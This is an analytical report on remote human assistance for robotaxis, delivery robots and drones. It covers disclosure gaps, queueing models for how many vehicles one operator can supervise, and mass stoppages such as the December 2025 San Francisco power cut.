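| Immobilisation | A vehicle stops in an active traffic lane on a public road and can't continue driving, so that someone has to retrieve it or drive it, at the scene or remotely | Driverless vehicles, in testing or in service |
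| System failure | A malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably, and a test driver takes over in response | Vehicles with a test driver |
| Hard braking | The vehicle brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 m/s (about 7 mph), in automated mode on a public road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more | Vehicles in testing |
| Collision | The same crash data, in the same format, as the federal government requires | All, in testing or in service |
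| Distance | Total miles travelled | All, in testing or in service |

An immobilisation report must include the road's speed limit, how many minutes passed before a person drove the vehicle, and what the company had tried first. It must also indicate whether the vehicle blocked an emergency vehicle, interfered with an emergency scene or stopped on rail tracks, and whether several of the company's vehicles were stuck at once.

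California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies applying to put a Level 4 car into service to submit a year's worth of data on test miles, collisions, hard braking and immobilisations.

The braking rule is a clear improvement, because two companies with the same sensor data should get the same count. The immobilisation rule is less consistent. Two robotaxis from different companies might each spend 20 minutes stuck behind the same lorry. One operator suggests a new path and the car drives off, while the other has to drive the car out remotely. Only the second company would have to report an immobilisation, although both cars blocked the lane for equally long. A company could therefore lower its count by replacing remote driving with advice, even if its cars got stuck just as often.

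None of the five reports shows how often cars request remote assistance. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies seeking to run driverless vehicles to tell the DMV what triggers a request, the response times, and the average and maximum communication delays, but a description of the triggers doesn't show how many requests there are.

### What companies have disclosed about remote help

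In February 2026, Senator Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles used remote assistance, per mile or per trip, and what share of sessions changed the vehicle's driving plan. All seven refused to say how often their remote staff step in, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that the frequency "varies". May Mobility, which runs automated shuttles, replied that comparing companies' figures could mislead because they lack a common standard. That is a good reason not to rank companies, but each company could still publish its own definition and trend.

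Waymo treats its request rate as a trade secret. In its letter to the senator, Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen materially, but gives no number. It also says that its cars sometimes request advice even when they could confidently proceed, and that they resolve the "vast majority" of requests themselves before anyone answers. Waymo could therefore report three very different numbers: requests sent, requests answered, and answers that changed what the car did. Motional, by contrast, says its cars usually stop or slow to a crawl and send a request with a proposed plan. Each request therefore probably means more work for Motional's staff than for Waymo's.

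| Company and date | What it disclosed | Type of help | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, February 2026 | About 70 remote staff on duty at a time, but no request rate | Advice, and handling of crashes and other incidents | None given for requests; the fleet has over 3,000 cars and drives over 4 million miles a week |
| Tesla, March 2026 | No rate or staff numbers | Advice, short low-speed nudges and, as a last resort, remote driving at up to 10 mph | None |
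| Zoox, March 2026 | No rate | Advice, such as a suggested path | None |
| Motional, March 2026 | Unusual static obstacles fell from about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% | Approval of the car's plan, or a suggested path | All remote interactions |

Motional's percentages show that the mix of requests changed, but not whether the total fell. Suppose there were 1,000 requests in 2022, 900 of them about static obstacles. If the other 100 stayed constant and the obstacle share fell to 6%, the total would be about 106. But the share would also be 6% if the total stayed at 1,000, with 60 requests about obstacles and 940 about other things. Motional attributes the change to better lane changing and obstacle avoidance, so some real reduction is likely.

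The most detailed public figures are for Cruise, which belonged to General Motors and no longer runs robotaxis. In November 2023, The New York Times reported that Cruise had about 1.5 operations workers per vehicle and that staff stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, replied that the mileage figure counted remote assistance sessions the cars opened, including many they resolved before anyone looked. He said the cars received remote assistance for 2 to 4% of their time in driverless mode. Cruise told CNBC that it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars.

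These figures could all be true, though they seem to conflict. At an average of 12 mph, a car that opened a session every four miles would open three an hour. If operators helped it for 3% of the time, or 108 seconds an hour, each session would average 36 seconds. The two staffing figures differ because one counts everyone who supported the cars and the other counts only remote assistants. Cruise lost its driverless permit after a crash in October 2023 and, according to the California State Assembly's paper, was accused of misrepresenting what had happened. Cruise's figures reflect the software and streets of that time, so they are no guide to today's fleets.

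### Operators on duty and vehicles on the road

The ratio of 43 Waymo cars per person on duty includes every car the company owns, whether or not it is being driven. Waymo says its fleet covers over four million miles a week. At an assumed average of 20 mph, that is 200,000 hours of driving. Dividing by the 168 hours in a week gives about 1,200 cars driving at any moment, or 17 for each person on duty. At an average of 15 mph, it would be about 1,600 cars, or 23 per person.

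The same figures imply an upper limit on how much help the cars can receive. With seventy people on duty at all times, staff work 11,760 hours a week, or about 1.8 minutes for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly trips. The real average must be lower, because staff also wait for requests and take breaks.

This ceiling doesn't show how many requests there were. If each took two minutes, the staff could answer at most about 350,000 a week, or fewer than one per trip. At 20 seconds each, they could answer 2.1 million, or more than five per trip. The staffing ratio alone therefore can't show whether the cars handle the vast majority of situations without asking for human input, although a commentary published by Human Progress takes the 70 staff as evidence that they do.

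A company also employs many more operators than it has on duty at any one time. Aurora's remote staff support its driverless lorries around the clock, working 12-hour shifts on three or four days a week. They average 42 hours a week, so each seat needs four employees, before allowing for holidays and illness. With the same shifts, Waymo would need at least 280 people to fill its 70 seats. Dividing the 1,200 cars on the road by 280 would give about four cars per person, for the same operation that has a ratio of 43.

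People on duty are not always at their desks. At May Mobility, a shift from 9:45 am to 6 pm includes 6 hours and 55 minutes of active work, or 84% of the shift.

The number of vehicles on the road can also depend on the remote staff. In its letter, Zoox says it monitors how busy these staff are and will make fewer robotaxis available, bring in more staff or move sessions to another centre if needed. A ratio measured after Zoox has withdrawn robotaxis shows how many the staff could handle that day, which may be fewer than the company had planned to run.

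According to the commentary published by Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, but have since loosened the rule. A legal minimum like this reflects the regulator's caution rather than how much help the cars needed, because a company would have had to hire the same number of operators even if its cars had never needed help.

### The Seoul robot that covered 99.2% of its route alone

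In December 2026, Rojas reported that a delivery robot in Seoul completed 99.2% of its route alone, citing The Korea Times. The newspaper's article, *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026), is based on an announcement by Woowa Brothers, which runs the Baemin food delivery platform. The figure therefore comes from the company's own count, not an independent study.

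Lee's headline applies the 99.2% figure to journeys, but the text applies it to distance. A Korean report on the same announcement, *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다* (변, 2026), confirms that 99.2% is the share of the total distance that the robots covered without human intervention. If 99.2% of journeys needed no help, an operator would step in on eight deliveries out of 1,000, but if the figure is for distance, an operator could have helped briefly on every delivery.

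The robots travel more than 7,000 kilometres a month, and 0.8% of that is 56 kilometres. If an operator typically guides a robot for 200 metres, that is 280 interventions a month, or one every 25 kilometres. If the operator only helps it over a kerb, for 10 metres at a time, that becomes 5,600 interventions, or one every 1.25 kilometres. An operator who only tells a waiting robot that it may cross the road might add nothing to the assisted distance, depending on how the company counts.

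Woowa Brothers also says that interventions per delivery have fallen to about one-eighth of their initial level. This is a better measure of the operator's work, but without the starting level, outsiders cannot tell whether the rate fell from eight per delivery to one or from 0.8 to 0.1.

One operator can now oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three at the launch in February 2025 and more than ten in April 2026. According to Lee, the company credits its new monitoring system, which assigns operators a task only when a robot needs help. At the launch, operators had to watch every robot continuously, so some of the increase comes from changing their job. The change may also have reduced the number of interventions, since operators who no longer watch the robots can't step in unasked.

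Most of those 20 robots are probably standing still at any given moment. In service for 14 hours a day, they accumulate 8,400 robot-hours in a 30-day month, so 7,000 kilometres in that time is an average of about 0.8 km/h, far below walking pace. *장마철에도 25분만에 '띵동'…로봇, 배달시장 '게임체인저' 부상* (전, 2026) gives a speed limit of 10 km/h for the older robots and 15 km/h for the new, lighter model. Even if the robots average only 5 km/h when moving, just three or four would be moving at once.

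According to the headline of Rojas's article, staff still steer the robot "through every crosswalk, jam and stuck wheel", but neither Lee nor 변 reports this. The Seoul figures are good evidence that the robots need much less help than they did in early 2025, but the figures don't show how often an operator steps in today, or where.

### When the rate falls but safety doesn't improve

A company can reduce requests by making its software wait longer before asking for help. Waymo's cars resolve most requests before anyone answers, so waiting a few more seconds would sharply reduce the request rate, while the driving and the useful advice could stay much the same. A higher threshold for asking can also do harm if cars continue without help they need.

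To check for this, the company can run the old threshold silently alongside the new one. Whenever only the old threshold would have triggered a request, reviewers look at what the car did next. They should also compare figures that don't depend on requests, such as collisions, hard braking and complaints per mile. If requests halve while hard braking increases, the cars may be continuing in situations where an operator should step in.

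Easier routes can have the same effect on the rate. Imagine a fleet that needs help once every 20 miles downtown and once every 100 miles in the suburbs:

| | Downtown miles | Suburban miles | Requests | Miles per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 8,000 | 2,000 | 420 | 24 |
| June | 2,000 | 8,000 | 180 | 56 |

The fleet sends 57% fewer requests in June, even though its cars have not improved on any kind of road. To correct for this, the company should calculate a separate rate for each kind of road and apply those rates to the same mix of miles. With January's mix, June's rates would again produce 420 requests. The company should do the same for weather and time of day, and should report newly entered areas separately because it has no earlier rate for them.

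Categories can also change. Motional told Senator Markey that it doesn't use "Remote Assistance Operators", but it has "Remote Vehicle Assistance" agents who approve plans and suggest paths, much as other companies' remote assistants do. Anyone counting by job title would conclude that Motional had no remote assistants, though nothing suggests that it chose the name to improve its figures. Within a company, a manager could reclassify quick confirmations as "status checks" and appear to halve the number of interventions.

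If the company has kept the facts of each event, it can reclassify a sample of old records under the new definition and publish counts under both definitions for a few months. Operator minutes per vehicle-hour provide another check, since regrouping events doesn't change the time spent on them. But the total has to cover every team, because a company could also shift work from remote assistants to customer service.

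Even a real fall in the intervention rate doesn't show that the remaining interventions go well. The office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote operator. That answer counts as one intervention, just as a correct one would. To find out how often operators are wrong, a company has to review a random sample of their answers, including those that caused no trouble because the car rejected the advice or the road happened to be clear.

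## Calculating how many vehicles an operator can supervise

A company can estimate how many operators it needs from how often its vehicles request help and how long each request occupies an operator. In a fleet of 100 robotaxis, for example, each vehicle might send 0.5 requests an hour, the same rate as the city robotaxis in the earlier comparison with motorway lorries, and each request might take an operator two minutes on average.

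### Fan-out

The simplest estimate comes from robotics. In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed measuring a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long a person can ignore it before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it working properly again. Together they give the fan-out, the number of robots one person can manage:

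fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a robot can work alone for six minutes after each two-minute interaction. In those six minutes the operator can attend to three other robots and return to the first just as it needs help, so the fan-out is four.

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), described how to measure fan-out, the number of robots one operator can supervise. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (2005), showed that it depends on the operator's interface as well as the robot's autonomy. A better screen shortens the interaction, so the same robot can have a higher fan-out in one control room than in another.

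Each robotaxi in the example fleet needs two minutes of help in every 120, which leaves 118 minutes of neglect time. The fan-out is 118 ÷ 2 + 1, or 60 cars per operator. But an operator can handle 60 cars only if each one needs help just as the operator finishes with the one before. If two cars get stuck at once, one has to wait.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting to the equation. A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. Their version is:

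fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

They measured these waits in a simulation in which 12 people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four military drones. Three people worked at each of four levels of decision support. Everyone did two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with 13.

Failure to notice a problem caused 63% of the waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. In the harder session, including all waiting time in the calculation cut the estimated fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the decision support. The reduction was smallest when the software armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds, and largest with a tool that highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. Operators using this tool became so absorbed in perfecting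 the schedule that they missed drones that needed them.

The percentages are rough because there were only three people per level. Cummings and Mitchell also inferred from inactivity that someone had missed a problem, so they could have counted a person who was silently thinking about it as unaware. Still, the result should concern companies whose operators have to spot trouble themselves. Alerts from the vehicle should remove much of this delay, but only for problems the vehicle detects.

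The corrected equation is also limited because it requires the waiting time, which depends on the number of vehicles the equation is supposed to calculate. If a robotaxi waits one minute on average, the fan-out falls from 60 to about 40. But a lone operator with 40 of these cars would keep each one waiting about four minutes. Cummings and Mitchell present their equation as an upper limit rather than an accurate prediction. A planner needs queueing theory to predict the wait.

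### From requests to utilisation

Before calculating waits, a planner should check whether the operators have enough time for the work at all. Utilisation is the share of their time that requests take up:

utilisation = N × r × h ÷ m

Here N is the number of vehicles, r is the number of requests per vehicle-hour, h is the handling time in hours, and m is the number of operators at their desks. With three operators, the example fleet has a utilisation of 100 × 0.5 × (1/30) ÷ 3, or 56%. Utilisation is 83% with two operators and 42% with four. One operator would have 100 minutes of work every hour.

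The formula also shows the problem with the original fan-out of 60 cars per operator. Utilisation would be exactly 100%, leaving the operator no time to handle a busy spell, take a break or do anything else.

Many planners therefore set the limit below 100% utilisation. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse above 70%. In the example, a 70% limit allows 42 cars per operator. Saephan and Sadler also cite evidence that performance suffers below 40%, when people have too little to do. They caution that nobody knows whether this range applies to m:N operations, and that the best range may vary by application.

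### How long requests wait

Even at 56% utilisation, some requests arrive when all three operators are busy. The standard way to calculate the resulting wait is the Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan staffing. It assumes that requests arrive independently and at random at a steady average rate, that any free operator can take the next one, and that nobody gives up waiting. It also assumes that handling times follow an exponential distribution, with many short requests and a few very long ones.

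The formula starts from the load, a, which is the average number of operators that the requests keep busy:

a = N × r × h

For the example fleet, a is 100 × 0.5 × (1/30), or 1.67. The probability C that a request has to wait is then:

C = T ÷ (S + T)

S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᵐ⁻¹/(m − 1)!

T = (aᵐ/m!) × m/(m − a)

S represents the states in which at least one operator is free, and T those in which all of them are busy. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The average wait, W, counts requests that don't wait at all as zero:

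W = C × h ÷ (m − a)

With three operators, S is 4.06 and T is 1.74, so C is 0.30. The average wait is 0.30 × 2 minutes ÷ 1.33, or 27 seconds.

| Operators | Utilisation | Requests that have to wait | Average wait | Requests that wait over 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83% | 76% | 4.5 minutes | 54% |
| 3 | 56% | 30% | 27 seconds | 8% |
| 4 | 42% | 10% | 5 seconds | 1% |

Adding a third operator shortens waits much more than adding a fourth. Two operators can handle 60 requests an hour and receive 50, so they take a long time to clear a queue. Waits are also uneven, which the averages don't show. Three operators answer 70% of requests immediately, and the other 30% wait an average of 90 seconds.

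At the original fan-out of 60 cars per operator, the load equals the number of operators, so the formula divides by zero and the modelled queue grows without limit. A real queue can't exceed the size of the fleet, because a car that is already waiting doesn't send another request. In a version of the model that accounts for this, about six of the 60 cars are stuck at any moment, and the average wait is over 11 minutes.

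A planner can also set an acceptable wait and calculate how many operators are needed to meet it. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) finds the lowest ratio of remote drivers to lorries that meets a target for the average queue. One of its scenarios has 125 remote drivers instead of 250 truck drivers.

### One shared queue or three separate ones

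The 27-second wait depends on the three operators sharing a queue. If each one watches a third of the fleet, utilisation is still 56%, but the average wait rises to 2.5 minutes because one operator can be idle while cars wait for another.

The benefit of sharing grows with the size of the operation:

| Vehicles | Operators sharing the queue | Vehicles per operator | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
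| 33 | 1 | 33 | 2.5 minutes |
| 100 | 3 | 33 | 27 seconds |
| 300 | 9 | 33 | 2 seconds |

A start-up that copied the supervision ratio of a company nine times its size would therefore give its passengers much longer waits, even with identical cars and equally good operators. Limiting operator utilisation does not ensure similar waits either. At 70% utilisation, requests wait an average of 4.7 minutes when one operator supervises 42 cars, but about nine seconds when ten operators share 420.

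The formula omits some drawbacks of sharing a queue. Every operator must know every city and type of vehicle in the fleet, and may be slower with unfamiliar ones. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found a correlation between specialisation and performance when several people supervised robots together. Their simulations also suggested that operators may be more effective when working below maximum capacity. If handling times in the example rose from 2 minutes to 2.5 because operators had to cover the whole fleet, the shared queue's average wait would be about 80 seconds, still well below 2.5 minutes.

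### NASA's model of an air taxi pilot's radio calls

Saephan and Sadler applied queueing theory to the experiment described earlier, in which licensed pilots made radio calls for four or 12 simulated air taxis. They used the M/M/1 model. The two Ms mean that calls arrive at random times and vary randomly in length, and the 1 means that one pilot handles them.

The researchers timed 1,117 calls from the recordings and excluded 42 that didn't follow the usual pattern, such as those in which the pilot didn't read back the controller's instruction. They had no data for between five and 11 aircraft, so they used a curve to estimate call lengths in that range. They took the curve's shape from a study of traffic avoidance in which pilots managed one, three or five aircraft. As in the air taxi experiment, pilots in that study made slightly shorter calls when they had more aircraft.

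Saephan and Sadler simulated 1,000 half-hour periods for each number of aircraft to find how often calls would arise. The air taxis started at random points on the route between San Jose and San Francisco, and each one added a call to the queue when it passed a reporting point. The pilot dealt with calls in order. When an air taxi landed, it immediately requested another departure, so the number in service stayed constant. Saephan and Sadler then put the resulting call rates into the M/M/1 formulas.

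| Aircraft | Utilisation | Average wait before a call | Longest queue in half an hour, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 6 seconds | 1.4 calls |
| 6 | 42% | 10 seconds | 2.1 calls |
| 8 | 55% | 17 seconds | 2.9 calls |
| 10 | 68% | 30 seconds | 3.9 calls |
| 12 | 80% | 56 seconds | 5.3 calls |

Going from four to 12 aircraft roughly triples the utilisation but makes the wait almost ten times as long. In one simulated run with 12 aircraft, the pilot talked to controllers for 11.5 minutes without a break. Six to ten aircraft would be about right under the 40–70% guideline.

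That range is too high for a supervision ratio, because radio calls are the only work in the model. A pilot with ten aircraft would be busy with calls 68% of the time, before handling any storm, battery fault or blocked landing site. The modeled pilot also starts the next call the instant the last one ends, which Saephan and Sadler acknowledge is unrealistic. With 12 aircraft, a four-second pause between calls would push the pilot's workload past 100% of the available time.

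Another simplification has the opposite effect, making the calculated wait too long. M/M/1 assumes that call lengths vary far more than they did in the experiment, where most were within about five seconds of the average. Correcting for this would reduce the 56-second wait to about 32 seconds. The calculation is therefore better for showing how quickly waits grow than for predicting any particular wait.

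### The Duke simulation of dispatchers

Formulas like these become hard to use when tasks interrupt one another or one event leads to another. *A Workload Model for Designing & Staffing Future Transportation Network Operations* (Nneji, 2019), a Duke University doctoral thesis supervised by Cummings, used simulation instead. Its program, SHADO, models the dispatchers who coordinate trains or flights from a control room. The trains and aircraft still have crews, but the dispatchers, like remote operators, must divide their attention among many vehicles.

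SHADO draws a random arrival time and duration for each task from patterns measured in real control rooms. Each task joins a dispatcher's queue, where it may wait its turn, move ahead of less important work, or expire, as an unanswered phone call does. An essential task can interrupt one already under way. Teams can consist of generalists who take any task or specialists who take only certain kinds. After many simulated shifts, the program reports each dispatcher's hourly utilisation and the tasks that dispatchers missed, left unfinished or got wrong.

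Nneji first checked the program by running the same cases in Arena, a commercial simulation package. She then compared the program's results with real operations at Rio Grande Pacific, whose dispatchers in Texas direct trains for 12 short freight railways and a commuter line, and at the regional airline Horizon Air.

The railway's computers had recorded how much of each hour freight dispatchers spent on the phone. Nneji compared six days of these records with six simulated days, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions, and found no significant difference for the morning, afternoon or night shift. Horizon Air had no such records, so Nneji compared the simulation with seven reports in which dispatchers estimated their own workload, and again found no significant difference. The railway's chief dispatcher also couldn't tell a real report of a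 year's phone time from a simulated one.

These checks are more thorough than most in this field, but weaker than they sound. With only six days or seven reports, the test could easily miss a moderate difference. The railway comparison also used days from the same periods as the data that went into the model, so it shows that SHADO can reproduce a familiar workload but doesn't test whether it can predict a new one. SHADO's predictions about automation are even less certain. Lacking real data, Nneji assumed that software assistance would shorten a task by 30% or 70%. The error rates came from a British method developed mainly for train drivers.

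Fleet size had the largest effect on dispatchers' performance when Nneji varied the settings, while shift length and the order in which they took tasks had little effect. When tasks arrived more often, missed and unfinished tasks rose more sharply than utilisation. Companies therefore have good reason to track missed tasks as well as utilisation, because a dispatcher can't be more than 100% busy, but the number of missed tasks can keep rising.

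### Testing the assumptions

Erlang C's assumption that requests arrive independently is often wrong, because a storm or a network fault can stop many vehicles at once. *Beyond safety drivers* (Hampshire, Bao and colleagues, 2020) estimated how many remote drivers American cities would need at peak times if 10% of vehicles were driverless. New York would need 103 if requests arrived independently and 122 if they arrived in large bursts, while Phoenix, with fewer vehicles, would need 43 and 54. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) considers an extreme case in which a national staff of 19,072 faces 147,000 simultaneous requests. An earlier study had estimated that this staff would be enough for normal peak-hour traffic.

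The way a company handles requests can also make them arrive in bursts. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in a study also titled *Beyond Safety Drivers*, analysed a system in which a car that expects trouble sends several possible scenarios for the next few seconds to different operators. If one car sends ten scenarios to a centre with four idle operators, six scenarios have to wait.

Demand also varies over the day. If the example fleet sends 50 requests an hour on average but 75 in the evening, the average wait with three operators rises from 27 seconds to 2.8 minutes at the peak. A planner therefore needs a separate calculation for each part of the day.

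Handling times cause trouble even when their average stays the same. Consider the lone operator with 33 cars:

| Handling times, all averaging 2 minutes | Average wait |
|---|---|
| Every request takes exactly 2 minutes | 1.25 minutes |
| Exponential, as Erlang C assumes | 2.5 minutes |
| 90% take 1 minute and 10% take 11 minutes | 4.1 minutes |

The third pattern is plausible for a centre where most requests need a quick confirmation but a few involve a crash or a frightened passenger. A company that knows only its average handling time could therefore be wrong about the wait by a factor of three.

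The average handling time may also change. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) notes that researchers have rarely studied how many routine requests an operator can handle with a given interface, so a company can't assume another company's handling time applies to its own operators. Operators may also hurry when the queue is long, which makes handling times look better when mistakes are most likely.

Fatigue has the opposite effect. In SHADO, tasks take 1% longer with each hour of a shift, so after eight hours a two-minute request takes about 2 minutes 10 seconds. This raises the average wait from 27 to 38 seconds with three operators, but doubles it from 4.5 minutes to about nine with two, because two operators have so little spare time to begin with. The 1% figure comes from a general model of fatigue, not from measurements of remote operators, but any small slowdown would have a similar effect on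 a team that is nearly always busy.

### Separate deadlines and priorities

Erlang C also treats every request as equally urgent. An average wait of 27 seconds is fine for a car on a quiet side street, but not for one on a railway crossing. A planner can instead divide requests into classes, each with its own arrival rate, handling time and deadline.

The deadline has to leave time for the operator to act. The drone over the garden had 150 seconds of spare charge, and its operator needed 40 seconds to respond, so the alert could wait 110 seconds at most.

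Suppose three operators share the queue, and 10 of the 50 requests an hour are urgent and 40 are routine. Both kinds still take two minutes on average. The table below compares three rules for choosing which request to answer next.

| Rule | Average urgent wait | Urgent requests waiting over 20 seconds | Urgent requests waiting over 110 seconds | Average routine wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In order of arrival | 27 seconds | 24% | 9% | 27 seconds |
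| Urgent requests first | 13 seconds | 19% | 3% | 30 seconds |
| Urgent requests first, interrupting routine ones if necessary | Under 1 second | 0.3% | Under 0.1% | 34 seconds |

Putting urgent requests first delays the others by only three seconds on average and prevents most of the very long waits. For the drone, it cuts the share of missed deadlines from 9% to 3%. But it does little to help meet a 20-second deadline, because an urgent request that arrives when every operator is busy still has to wait for one to finish.

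Interrupting routine requests solves this problem in the table, but the calculation leaves out the time an operator needs to work out the scene again afterwards. It is also unsafe to interrupt an operator who is driving a car remotely or watching one through a manoeuvre. A company could instead reserve an operator for urgent requests, but that operator would spend most of the shift waiting. If the classes of request also have different handling times, the simple formulas no longer apply, and the planner needs a simulation like SHADO.

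Answering urgent requests first can't make up for having too few operators. With two operators and no interruptions, urgent requests would still wait 55 seconds on average, and routine ones 5.5 minutes. The company also has to decide how many missed deadlines it can accept in each class of request, which depends on what the vehicle does when nobody answers. Missing 3% of deadlines for hovering drones will annoy some customers, because those drones fly home with their parcels, but missing 3% for cars stopped on railway crossings would be indefensible.

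## Planning for many exceptions at once

The Erlang C formula assumes that requests arrive independently, but in a common-cause exception, one event affects several vehicles at once. For example, a power cut can cause the same problem for every car in a district within minutes.

The example fleet of 100 robotaxis sends 50 requests an hour, and its three operators answer them after an average wait of 27 seconds. If the requests were independent, the company could wait longer than the age of the universe for 20 of them to arrive in the same minute, but a power cut could cause that many at any time.

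### Twenty cars and three operators

Suppose 20 cars stop together, all three operators are free and each case takes two minutes. The operators clear three cars every two minutes, so 18 have left after 12 minutes and the last two after 14:

time to clear the last vehicle = (vehicles ÷ operators, rounded up) × handling time = 7 × 2 minutes = 14 minutes

The average car stands still for 7.7 minutes, even if no other requests arrive. In practice, the rest of the fleet would keep sending ordinary requests, which take up nearly half of the operators' time, so clearing the backlog would take roughly 25 minutes.

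Average figures don't show this, because one such burst a week adds only 40 minutes of work to the 504 hours that three operators spend at their desks. That raises utilisation by about 0.1 percentage points.

A larger team helps less when many cars stop at once than it does with ordinary requests. If a fifth of the fleet stops, three operators with 100 cars need 14 minutes to clear them, and so do nine operators with 300 cars. The larger company may even do worse, because big teams share ordinary work so efficiently that it could cut its staff to seven and still answer these requests after an average of 19 seconds. Clearing 60 stopped cars would then take 18 minutes.

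The calculation changes if one action can resolve the whole group. Suppose an operator needs four minutes to establish that a district has lost power and to tell all 20 stopped cars how to proceed. If this works for 17 of them and the other three need individual help, the last car leaves after six minutes. With 200 cars and the same success rate, 30 would need individual help and the last would leave after 24 minutes. Handling all 200 one by one would take more than two hours.

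### Causes that reach many vehicles

Aptima reports that one group of participants at the NASA working group's July 2025 meeting listed "common modes" that a safety review should consider, including the command link, satellite positioning, weather, software, hacking and the operations centre. The next table covers the main shared causes for cars and aircraft. Its last column matters because some causes also disable the help the company was counting on.

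| Shared cause | What many vehicles face at once | What else it may disable |
|---|---|---|
| Power cut | Dark traffic signals and congested junctions | Mobile networks, depots and chargers |
| Weather | Blocked routes, detours and shrinking energy reserves | Nearby landing sites |
| Loss of communications | No way to request or receive help | Every remedy that needs a message from the control room |
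| Loss of satellite positioning | Uncertainty about where they are | Automatic flights home that rely on the same signal |
| Software fault | The same failure in every vehicle with that version | The safe-stop function, if it shares the faulty part |
| Closed airspace | New routes, or an early return | Landing sites, if too many aircraft divert to the same one |

A software or system fault can stop vehicles that are far apart. On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China. Reuters (2026) reported that police blamed a "system failure" and that a traffic officer put the number of cars at 100 or more. Passengers tried to reach customer service from inside the cars, and one posted a video of unanswered calls, according to The Star's *Wuhan police* (2026). A company therefore has to plan for bursts of both phone calls from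 passengers and requests from vehicles.

### The San Francisco power cut

The best-documented case began on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff before going. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment.

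Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission a fuller account in January, explaining that a car that has asked for confirmation waits until it gets an answer. The city's version followed in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the transport agency filed on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments as well. Together they give this sequence:

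| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first signals fail, and Waymo's cars cope for several hours |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters arriving at the substation find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise well above the usual volume, and answers slow down |
| 5:28 pm | City staff call Waymo about a car blocking an ambulance |
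| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 pm | Reports to the city about automated vehicles reach their peak |

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of the cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside assistance. Some cars stopped more than once, although KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), both reported the figure as about 1,500 stalled robotaxis. After over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo also points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

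Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one for every four signals crossed. The cars could mostly handle dark signals, and the trouble came from the minority of cases in which they sent requests to human operators. Waymo has not published how many requests there were or how long the stops lasted, so outsiders can't reconstruct the queue of requests.

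A power cut is worse than the simple burst of 20 cars because a car that gets an answer soon reaches another dark signal. Suppose each of the 100 cars in the example fleet reaches a dark signal every three minutes and asks for confirmation at a quarter of them. That adds 500 requests an hour, ten times the usual number. Even at 20 seconds each, these requests would occupy 2.8 operators, in addition to the 1.7 needed for ordinary requests. A team of three would fall further behind until enough cars were standing still to slow new requests.

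The delays affected people who had nothing to do with Waymo. SFMTA found 42 separate reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One ambulance arrived 40 minutes late, and one public transport vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city says its figures are probably too low because its staff had more urgent work than filling in reports. It has records of at least four cases in which first responders had to move a car themselves, while Waymo knows of two.

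Fortune (2025) quotes Phil Koopman, who proposed the six human roles described earlier, as calling the event an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The timeline supports him. The cars worked as designed, but nobody had adapted the confirmation rule to a fleet that large, and service continued for almost an hour after requests surged. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks. Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog of requests, so it is unclear how much lost connections contributed.

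At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it hadn't stopped sooner because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations and because the electricity company's estimates of when power would return had proved too optimistic, The Voice of San Francisco reports. Waiting was reasonable if power was about to return, but a company that relies on someone else's forecast also needs a limit, such as a certain number of unanswered requests, at which it acts whatever the forecast.

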